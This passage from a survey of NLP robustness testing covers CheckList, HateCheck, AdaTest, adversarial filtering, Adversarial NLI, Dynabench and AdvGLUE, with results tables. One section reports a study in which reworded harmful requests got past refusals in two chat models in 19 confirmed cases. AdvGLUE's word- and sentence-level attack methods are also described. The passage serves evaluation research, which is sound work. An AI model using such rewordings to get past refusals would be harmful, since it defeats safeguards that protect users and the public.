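| Is Jordan Perry an advisor? / Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor? | No | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| How can I become more optimistic? / How can I become less pessimistic? | Yes | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm? | No | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| Two questions on how to become a certain kind of person, "not biased" in one and "biased" in the other | No | 18.6 | 0.0 |
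| Real pairs, with the two questions in reverse order | Same answer as before | 4.4 | 2.2 |

BERT's rates are lowest in the last row, but the fault there may be the most basic, since whether two questions are duplicates does not depend on their order.

A large BERT model scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, about the human level. But given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?", it answered "Mark". It failed every test of this kind and every test of "the former" and "the latter". Some of its errors followed stereotypes. Given passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is", it named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the names reversed, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", it wrongly named the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time.

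### Two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues then checked whether the method helped other people. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service, without showing the team their own tests. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered things that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, such as the hashtag "#IHateYou". The team found many new bugs in a product that it already tested extensively. But the exercise had no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing by any method might have found some of these bugs.

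The second study had a comparison group. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience of language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing BERT on Quora questions. Six had no guidance, six had CheckList's descriptions of capabilities, and six had the descriptions plus the template tools. They wrote only minimum functionality tests, and rated the severity of each failure from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (too serious for any model in use). These are averages per person:

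| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounted for most of the improvement, raising the average from 2.2 bugs to 5.5. The templates added only 0.7 more, even though they produced about forty times as many cases per test, and with six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The participants rated their own bugs, but another rater gave nearly identical totals.

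The choice of model probably helped too. Ribeiro and colleagues had already found failures in this BERT model under most of the headings on their list, so a tester would find a bug under almost any heading. The list might help less with a model with fewer faults.

### What a failure rate measures

BERT failed 84.8% of CheckList's sentences with a negation at the end, but it correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation. Both figures can be right because a real review with a "not" in it usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, which the CheckList sentences omit by design. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this an advantage because it isolates the skill of handling negation. But the 84.8% is a share of sentences that testers chose to generate, so it does not predict how often BERT will misjudge real reviews.

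A large number of cases also makes a failure rate look more precise than it is. Cases from one template differ by a word or two, so a model tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. If the outcomes of n cases have a correlation of ρ with each other, they give an estimate only as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases would. With a correlation of 0.5, 500 cases are equivalent to about two independent ones. A second template is therefore usually more informative than several hundred more cases from the first. RoBERTa failed 34.4% of the "before 10pm" and "after 10pm" pairs but none of the pairs that asked about someone's life before and after becoming, say, an agent, so neither figure alone is its failure rate on "before" and "after".

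Some of the failures result from how the comparison was set up. BERT and RoBERTa failed 94.6% and 81.8% of the tests with plainly neutral sentences, but SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, so neither model had trained on a neutral example. Their predictions counted as neutral only when their confidence was low. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, measured an average confidence of 0.97 for a similar BERT model on the CheckList sentiment suite, far outside the neutral range. The failures show that such a model is unsuitable for neutral text, but they are weak evidence about whether it understands the words.

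The same overconfidence makes some directional tests almost impossible to fail. One test adds "I used to think" to a statement and requires that the model not become more confident, but a model that is already 97% confident has little room to do so. Luz de Araujo and Roth also objected that confidence is not the same as strength of feeling, since a model can be quite certain that a review is mildly positive.

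Templates can also multiply a labelling mistake. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released Quora suite wrongly labelled pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates. RoBERTa's published failure rate was 100% both on pairs of this kind and on pairs such as "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which really are duplicates. If the published figures used the mistaken labels, RoBERTa classified every pair of both kinds as "not duplicate" and was right about all of the first kind.

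### HateCheck

Adversarial GLUE reused some of CheckList's items, and *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied its method to models that detect hate speech. Röttger and colleagues took more care than CheckList had over what to test and whether the labels were right. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, which gave them 59 candidate behaviours. They kept 29, leaving out matters such as humour, where people disagree about what counts as hateful.

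Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful statements. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators labelled each of 3,901 cases. The researchers removed 22 cases for which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

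They tested two BERT models, each trained on a different set of tweets, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Cases | BERT, first set | BERT, second set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
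| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective recognised most of the hate but also flagged nearly all the sentences that negated it and most of those that condemned it. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it labelled almost everything harmless, and it caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases. The overall average can also mislead. Hateful cases make up 68.8% of HateCheck, so a program that always answered "hateful" would score higher than either BERT model (63.2% and 60.2%).

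Templates were especially useful for comparing groups, because the sentences were identical except for the group's name. The first BERT model got 34.9% of cases right for women and between 69% and 74% for each of the other six groups.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used that suite to test ChatGPT. Like contrast sets, these tests can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't establish that it has a general skill.

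### Training a model to pass the tests

A developer who finds such failures may want to train the model on similar cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth examined what happens then. They took BERT models already fine-tuned on ordinary data, trained them further on part of the CheckList suites, and tested them on new cases of the same kinds. They combined the suite pass rate s and the ordinary test score t into a harmonic mean, G = 2st / (s + t), from which the pass rates can be recovered:

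| Task | Ordinary test, before → after | Suite pass rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.7 → 82.3 | 60 → 100 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3 → 89.4 | 63 → 98 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD, exact match) | 84.6 → 3.8 | 56 → about 90 |

The reading model passed about nine tenths of its suite after it had almost completely lost the ability to answer SQuAD questions. On ordinary questions and invariance tests, some of these models returned only the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. Such answers pass the invariance tests because they rarely change when someone adds a typo. The same models still got nearly all the minimum functionality tests right.

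Sentiment models learned a similar shortcut. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained one only on invariance and directional tests. It then labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews as negative, when 47% actually were, and fewer than 1% of the minimum functionality cases as negative, when 43% actually were. It had learned to give one answer for each kind of text.

Mixing ordinary examples into the second round of training prevented most of this damage. To see whether the models had learned anything general, Luz de Araujo and Roth held out a single behaviour, then a whole capability, then a whole type of test. These are the combined scores G for the mixed training:

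| Task | Ordinary training only | All behaviours in training | One behaviour held out | Capability held out | Test type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The score rose by about 20 points on every task for behaviours that appeared in training. When the researchers held out an entire capability, the gain shrank to 7 points for sentiment and 1 for duplicate questions, and the reading comprehension score fell by 4. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the behaviours used in training.

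Training on one behaviour can harm a closely related one. Swapping the names in "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" keeps the meaning, but swapping them in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes it. A model trained on only one of these patterns learns that questions with swapped names are always duplicates, or never are, and gets the other pattern wrong. McCoy and colleagues had seen the same effect with passive sentences in HANS.

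In *Checking HateCheck*, an earlier study of hate speech, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on parts of HateCheck. Accuracy improved on held-out individual behaviours and target groups, but not on whole held-out classes of behaviour, and performance on ordinary tweets fell. They later advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods then available.

### Tests written by a language model

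CheckList depends on people to think of the right test sentences. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) gives much of that work to GPT-3. Its tool, AdaTest, shows GPT-3 a few existing tests on a topic and has it write many more. The target model answers them all, and the tester reviews only those the model fails or nearly fails. The tester keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round.

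One tester used this process to find sentences about bad food that Microsoft's service would classify as positive. The service put the probability that "This is not good" was positive at 0. That probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and, after further rounds, to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". CheckList's own tests on the same topics had found failure rates of only 4% and 0% for this service. A low failure rate can therefore simply mean that the tests left out the sentences the service gets wrong.

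Ten experts used AdaTest and CheckList in eight-minute sessions and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Another 24 people with no technical background tested a toxicity detector and found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as when they wrote every sentence themselves. Because AdaTest searches for failures, these counts measure how quickly people find them, not how common they are.

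Ribeiro and Lundberg also fine-tuned models on the failures and retested them, because a repair often creates a new fault. One model trained on neutral sentences about immigration then classified "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral too, and another round of testing and training corrected it. But it is hard to know when to stop testing. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined a Quora model that Ribeiro and Lundberg had repaired for six CheckList concepts until new failures were difficult to find. A different tool quickly found about five more kinds of bug per concept.

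### Metamorphic tests of language models and agents

Most current language models write free text instead of choosing from a few labels, so their answers are harder to check automatically. Tests that only compare two answers are therefore attractive. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research that could serve as such tests.

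de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven open models as reasoning agents, though the task was only to write out solutions to science problems. Each of 19 problems appeared in eight versions, including the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts in a different order and one set in a business. The team turned each solution into a vector, measured its similarity to a reference solution, and called the model stable if this score changed by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, met that standard 79.6% of the time, against 69.7% for a much larger model from the same family.

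The team concluded that size does not predict robustness, but the evidence is limited. Nineteen problems in eight versions give only 152 comparisons per model. One version adds a misleading contrast, so it does not strictly preserve the meaning. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether the final answer is right, and a model can be consistently wrong. Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions were less similar to the reference solutions (0.514) than those of Hermes-4-70B (0.667), which was stable only 50.7% of the time.

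Feng (2026) measured how well a program can score on consistency alone in *JevBench*, which tests small models that give probabilities for fixed answers. The benchmark uses 50 relations that need no labels. For example, the probabilities of "yes" to a question and to its negation should add up to 1, within 0.05. The 21 models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. A program that ignored the question and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4, but got only 39.8% of the answers right. Feng therefore reports accuracy alongside consistency.

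The answer format can also exaggerate the effect of rewording. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to each of 900 questions. In the main experiment, the seven models had to answer in a single token, so they could not write out any working. A random word such as "banana" lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9%. When the model could answer freely, its accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 77.7%.

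Across the seven models, adding random words lowered scores by an average of 5.9 percentage points with one-token answers and 1.5 with free-form answers. Across all five kinds of added word, scores fell by a statistically significant amount in 24 of 35 comparisons with one-token answers, but in only 4 of 35 with free-form answers. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, since random words still lowered its free-form score by 3.9 points, slightly more than under the one-token limit. But most of the sensitivity in the main experiment came from limiting answers to one token, which people rarely do in ordinary use.

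### Tests based on developers' own claims

Ribeiro and colleagues chose what to test from a general list of capabilities. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, started instead from system cards, in which developers describe a model's behaviour and risks. They found 56 safety claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could check only 29 of them by sending prompts, and an existing safety benchmark had relevant prompts for just 17 of those.

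The team then ran a form of invariance test. If a model refuses a harmful request, it should also refuse a reworded version with the same intent. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to refuse the original and comply with a reworded version, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them. In the others, the rewording had changed the intent or the model had not really complied.

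*AEON* (2022) had already reported that automatically generated test cases can be unnatural and cause false alarms, and here human reviewers rejected about 94% of the flagged failures. The 19 confirmed cases still contradicted six of the nine claims that the team could test by looking for refusals.

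## Building datasets from examples that a model gets wrong

AdaTest uses a model's mistakes to find more bugs in the same model. Dataset builders have also used mistakes to make benchmarks harder. In adversarial filtering, a program removes the examples that a chosen model finds easy. In adversarial data collection, people write new examples to try to make a chosen model answer wrongly. In both methods, the chosen model is called the adversary model.

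### SWAG and its machine-written endings

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. A model gets one caption and the start of the next, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and chooses one of four endings. The correct ending comes from the real caption ("nervously sets her fingers on the keys"). Crowdworkers who write wrong answers tend to leave annotation artifacts, so a small language model wrote the wrong endings instead. Machine-written text has its own artifacts, which adversarial filtering was meant to remove.

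The language model wrote 1,023 endings for each question. A program then chose nine of them in a loop:

1. It split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. It trained a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. For each test question, it looked for wrong endings that the classifier had rated below the real one. It replaced two of these with endings from the pool that the classifier found more convincing.
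4. It made a new random split and started again, until the classifier stopped getting worse.

The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then compared the real ending with five of the machine-written endings that remained, and the team dropped any that the workers preferred to the real one or called gibberish.

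On the finished questions, a majority vote of five people was right 88% of the time, while the best model, which used ELMo, got 59.2%. Another ELMo model got about 43% from the endings alone, compared with 25% for guessing. The endings therefore still contained some clues to the right answer, as Zellers and colleagues acknowledged.

### How BERT nearly solved SWAG

BERT appeared within months and scored over 86%. In a follow-up, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on damaged versions of SWAG to find out why:

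| What BERT received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The context and the endings | 86.7 |
| The endings only | 74.8 |
| The endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4 |

BERT could answer most questions without the context or any sensible word order, so it was probably recognising the style of the machine-written endings.

The team then repeated the filtering with a large version of BERT as the adversary. With SWAG's original endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the older language model that generated them had produced too few that BERT misclassified. With endings generated by OpenAI's GPT, accuracy fell below 30%. A better filter would not have made SWAG hard for BERT, because a filter can only select from the endings the generator produces.

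HellaSwag used GPT to generate wrong endings and BERT to filter out the ones that were easy to detect. It also added how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions, with endings two sentences long. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to write something absurd, which people noticed but BERT often failed to detect. On the shorter video captions, people at first got only 60% right, because many of GPT's endings were plausible. Crowdworkers flagged these endings, and replacing them raised human accuracy to 94% and also raised BERT's score.

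People scored 95.6% on the final 70,000 questions, and BERT scored 47.3%. The questions were also hard for models that had played no part in the filtering. The ELMo model that had scored 59% on SWAG got 33.3%. A weaker filter left easier questions. When the team filtered WikiHow endings with a smaller version of BERT, the larger one scored 63%.

Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take over 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. They proposed that once a model solved the benchmark, researchers should use that model to build the next version.

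### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a large supply of wrong answers to swap in and retrains the adversary in every round. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) instead removes whole questions and runs the large model only once.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the filtering algorithm AFLite for a test based on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Each pair is thus a small contrast set. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by three other workers.

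AFLite then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use RoBERTa to turn every other question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
2. Train many simple linear classifiers on the embeddings, each on a different random subset, and have each one predict the answers to the questions outside its subset.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
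4. Remove the highest-scoring questions, up to a fixed number, provided their scores reach a threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining questions. Stop when a round removes fewer than the fixed number, or when too few questions remain.

A small example uses six of the workers' questions and invented scores. Six classifiers each train on two questions and predict the other four, so each question gets four predictions. The threshold is 0.75, and each round removes at most two questions.

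| Question | Right answer | Correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monkey played with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them *exciting*. | balls | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| The same, with *dull* | blocks | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| William climbed beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because he was *weak*. | William | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| The same, with *strong* | Jason | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
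| Robert woke up at 9:00 while Samuel woke up at 6:00, so he had *less* time to get ready. | Robert | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| The same, with *more* | Samuel | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

AFLite removes the "exciting" and "weak" questions. In the next round, six new classifiers each train on two of the four remaining questions and predict the other two, so every question gets three predictions. Suppose the classifiers get "strong" right three times, "more" twice, and "dull" and "less" once each. Only "strong" reaches the threshold, so AFLite removes it and stops. "Dull" stays in the dataset because the questions that made it predictable have been removed.

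The real AFLite removed the monkey and William pairs and kept the Robert pair. In the removed pairs, a positive word goes with the thing or person described positively, so a model can answer by matching tone without understanding the situation. A filter based on individual words would miss this pattern.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues explained why removing the highest scores makes sense. If S is the current set of questions, the accuracy that the simple classifiers can expect on unseen questions is the average score:

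expected accuracy = (1/|S|) × Σ score(i), summed over every question i in S

In the example, this is 4.25 / 6, or 71%. Removing the two questions that score 1.00 would lower it to 56% if the other scores stayed the same. The scores change after every removal, so the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the hardest possible subset, but checking every subset would take far too long.

For WinoGrande, AFLite used 64 classifiers, each trained on 10,000 questions, and removed up to 500 questions per round. It cut about 47,000 questions to 12,282, which implies roughly 70 rounds. People scored 94.0% on the resulting test set and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. Given only the text starting just before the blank, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

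RoBERTa got its 79.1% after training on nearly 41,000 questions, including most of those that the filter had removed. When trained only on the 9,248 questions that the filter kept, it did no better than chance. When trained on about 10,000 questions drawn at random from the larger set, it scored 74.7% on the same filtered test. Training on the discarded questions therefore helped RoBERTa answer the hard ones, which is difficult to explain if the discarded questions contained only shortcuts.

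Filtering also broke up many of the twin pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) put the figure at slightly more than half. A question without its twin no longer works as a contrast set. The 2022 paper also objected that many of the sentences are not true Winograd schemas. By then, one system had scored 91.2%, though *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4.

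### Accuracy before and after filtering

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI with three different models supplying the embeddings. They filtered the training and test examples in the same way, then trained new models. The columns give accuracy in per cent:

| Who answered | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM, an older network | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
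| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above humans on the original data but 15.2 points below them after the strictest filtering. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on an equally small random sample of SNLI. Its accuracy also fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI.

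But human accuracy on SNLI also fell, by 10.3 points, a third as much as RoBERTa's. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that the filter may remove questions that are genuinely easy along with those that contain a shortcut. The filter measures only whether a classifier can predict the answer, not why. The hypothesis-only score also stayed well above chance, so some of the old artifacts remained.

The filtered data were useful for training when enough of them were left. With looser settings, AFLite kept 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 pairs. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa did better when trained on the filtered pairs than on the full set. Its scores on the three versions of the word-overlap rule rose from 88%, 28% and 22% to 94%, 46% and 39%. The two training sets gave about equal results on most other diagnostic tests.

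### Adversarial NLI and its three rounds

A filter can only choose among existing examples. To build the ANLI dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people write new ones for a model to answer. A crowdworker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The worker saw the model's prediction immediately and, if it was right, tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

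A wrong prediction might just mean that the writer had mislabelled the hypothesis, so two other people checked each example the model got wrong. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as valid. If they disagreed, a third person decided. Writers earned a bonus for each valid example that fooled the model.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again with new passages. The test sets contained only valid examples that had fooled the model, while the training sets also included failed attempts.

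| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| NLI data it had trained on | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles |
| Attempts that validly fooled it | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

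FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI. Using several RoBERTa models in turn kept workers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. The new kinds of text explain the small rise in the model error rate in round 3, since the rate on Wikipedia passages fell to 6.9%.

In one example from round 3, a news item describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it "neutral".

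Accuracy on the three test sets was as follows, where guessing would get about 33%:

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT | All of the above and ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | All of the above and ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | All of the above and ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

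BERT scored zero in round 1 because that test contains only examples it got wrong. RoBERTa's fall from 73.8% to 44.4% partly reflects the same selection, since RoBERTa was the adversary in the other two rounds. XLNet, which was never the adversary, trailed RoBERTa by 6 points in round 1 but led it in the later rounds. XLNet's score also fell by 19 points, so the later rounds seem harder in general. In wider experiments, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) also found that such datasets are harder in general and put the adversary at a further disadvantage (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*).

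The writers left clues to the labels in their hypotheses. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Adding the passage raised the score by less than three points in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues took this small gain as a sign of how hard the tests were, but almost all of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing in those rounds could have come from the wording of the hypotheses.

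### Dynabench

Nie and colleagues argued that a benchmark built this way need never saturate, because researchers could always collect another round. Facebook, now Meta, tried to make this routine with Dynabench, a website where anyone could try to fool current models. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) proposed measuring a model by how easily people could fool it. The result also depends on how skilled and persistent those people are, so models can be compared this way only if similar people test them.

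The *Dynabench* site (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) began with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. The NLI task started a fourth round of ANLI, using two different kinds of model as adversaries so that the data would not be tied too closely to either. On the sentiment task, workers wrote more varied sentences when they edited a line from a real review than when they started from scratch.

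*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the platform with a service that ran submitted models on its own computers and also measured their speed, memory use and robustness. *Dynatask* (2022) let outside researchers set up their own tasks. Facebook AI (2021) counted 400,000 raw examples and eight published papers after the platform's first year.

Facebook later handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. By then, according to MLCommons, the site had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* working group adopted it for research on datasets. Dynabench outlasted its first tasks as a shared tool for collecting data and running benchmarks. To keep a single benchmark permanently ahead of the models, people would have had to keep writing new rounds of examples, and each valid example would have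 taken more attempts as the models improved.

### Training on questions written to fool a model

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested whether such data make better training material. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, a similar model, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions on each. Workers trying to fool a model earned an extra $0.15 for each question that did.

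The researchers then built training sets of equal size. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another drew at random from everything that the same workers had written, whether or not it had worked. A third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each, in per cent:

| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random attempts to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
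|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the first two test sets, whose writers had also tried to fool a model. Training on ordinary questions worked better on the other four. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve datasets from other sources when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones.

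Questions that fooled BERT were usually worse training data than a random sample of all attempts to fool it, partly because they left out much of what ordinary readers ask. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided asking for them. In samples of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 attempts and only 50 successful attempts.

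### Twenty rounds instead of one

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of data collection was too few. They chose ten paragraphs from old books and had crowdworkers write NLI hypotheses about them for 20 rounds, at 550 per round. One group had no model to fool, a second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Eight researchers wrote a separate test set of about 1,000 hypotheses on the same paragraphs, without using a model.

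For the first four rounds, the ordinary hypotheses were the best training data. After that, they helped little, while the adversarial ones kept improving the models. After 20 rounds, a model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. A model trained on data from the unchanging adversary fell between the two. The third group's hypotheses were also more varied and contained fewer annotation artifacts than the ordinary ones.

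Results from the early rounds match what Kaushik and colleagues had found. With a single adversary and little data, writers concentrate on the few tricks that work, and the training set becomes lopsided. When researchers retrain the adversary, old tricks stop earning a bonus, so writers have to find new ones. Over many rounds, the data can cover more of the task than examples written in the ordinary way.

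Retraining can't be the whole explanation, because even the unchanging adversary eventually led to better data than no adversary. The amount of writing per passage probably mattered too. Wallace and colleagues kept about 700 hypotheses for each paragraph, while the BERT training sets in the earlier study had about three questions per passage. The first few questions about a passage can cover the obvious things, which a model needs to learn. After several hundred, writers who aren't trying to fool a model mostly repeat one another, while those who are get pushed towards something new.

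The two studies also tested different kinds of generalization. Kaushik and colleagues tested models on datasets with new passages and different styles of question, while Wallace and colleagues tested them on new hypotheses about the ten paragraphs the models had trained on. Wallace and colleagues expected the advantage to carry over to a much larger collection of texts, but did not test models on any new passages.

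## Adversarial GLUE and its successors

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark that mostly alters existing GLUE questions, whereas crowdworkers wrote new ones for Adversarial NLI. The alterations are meant to preserve the correct answer, unlike those in most contrast sets, which change it. They draw on 14 kinds of adversarial example that earlier researchers had developed. Models that averaged above 90 on the original tasks scored about 60 at best on the altered ones. Automatic attacks also proved unreliable, because the team discarded about nine in ten of the altered questions that had fooled a model.

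### How AdvGLUE changes a question

AdvGLUE covers SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Wang and colleagues left out WNLI because it had too little data. They also left out CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, because no well-defined automatic attack existed for it. A typo or an awkward synonym could easily change the correct label.

They started from GLUE's development sets, taking a sample of 1,000 questions from the larger tasks. These are some of their examples, with the wrong answer that the attacked models gave:

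| Kind of change | Example | Correct answer | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | "matching" becomes "mathcing" | entailment | contradiction |
| Word with a similar vector | "chest" becomes "torso" | not duplicates | duplicates |
| Word that BERT predicts from the context | "far less funny" becomes "far smaller funny" | negative | positive |
| Word from a database of meanings | "influenced your life" becomes "infected your life" | duplicates | not duplicates |
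| New sentence structure | "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" becomes "You can learn MMA at 24?" | not duplicates | duplicates |
| Distracting addition | "and true is true" at the end of a hypothesis | entailment | contradiction |
| Human-written, about time | "this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" | positive | negative |
| Human-written, about numbers | The premise has "in 3 hours" and the hypothesis "in less than 6 hours" | entailment | contradiction |

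Typically, a word-level program finds the words that most affect the model's answer and tries replacing them. One program combines several sources of replacements and looks for the fewest changes that make the model answer wrongly. At the sentence level, some programs paraphrase the text, while simple rules add a random web address or a tautology.

The human-written items in Adversarial GLUE come from earlier datasets. They include CheckList cases on negation and time, number problems from an older NLI test, pairs from Adversarial NLI, and Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. People wrote some of these items as templates rather than one by one.

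The finished test set has 4,978 questions, of which 2,546 have word-level changes, 1,685 have sentence-level changes, and 747 are human-written.

### How the team filtered the attacks

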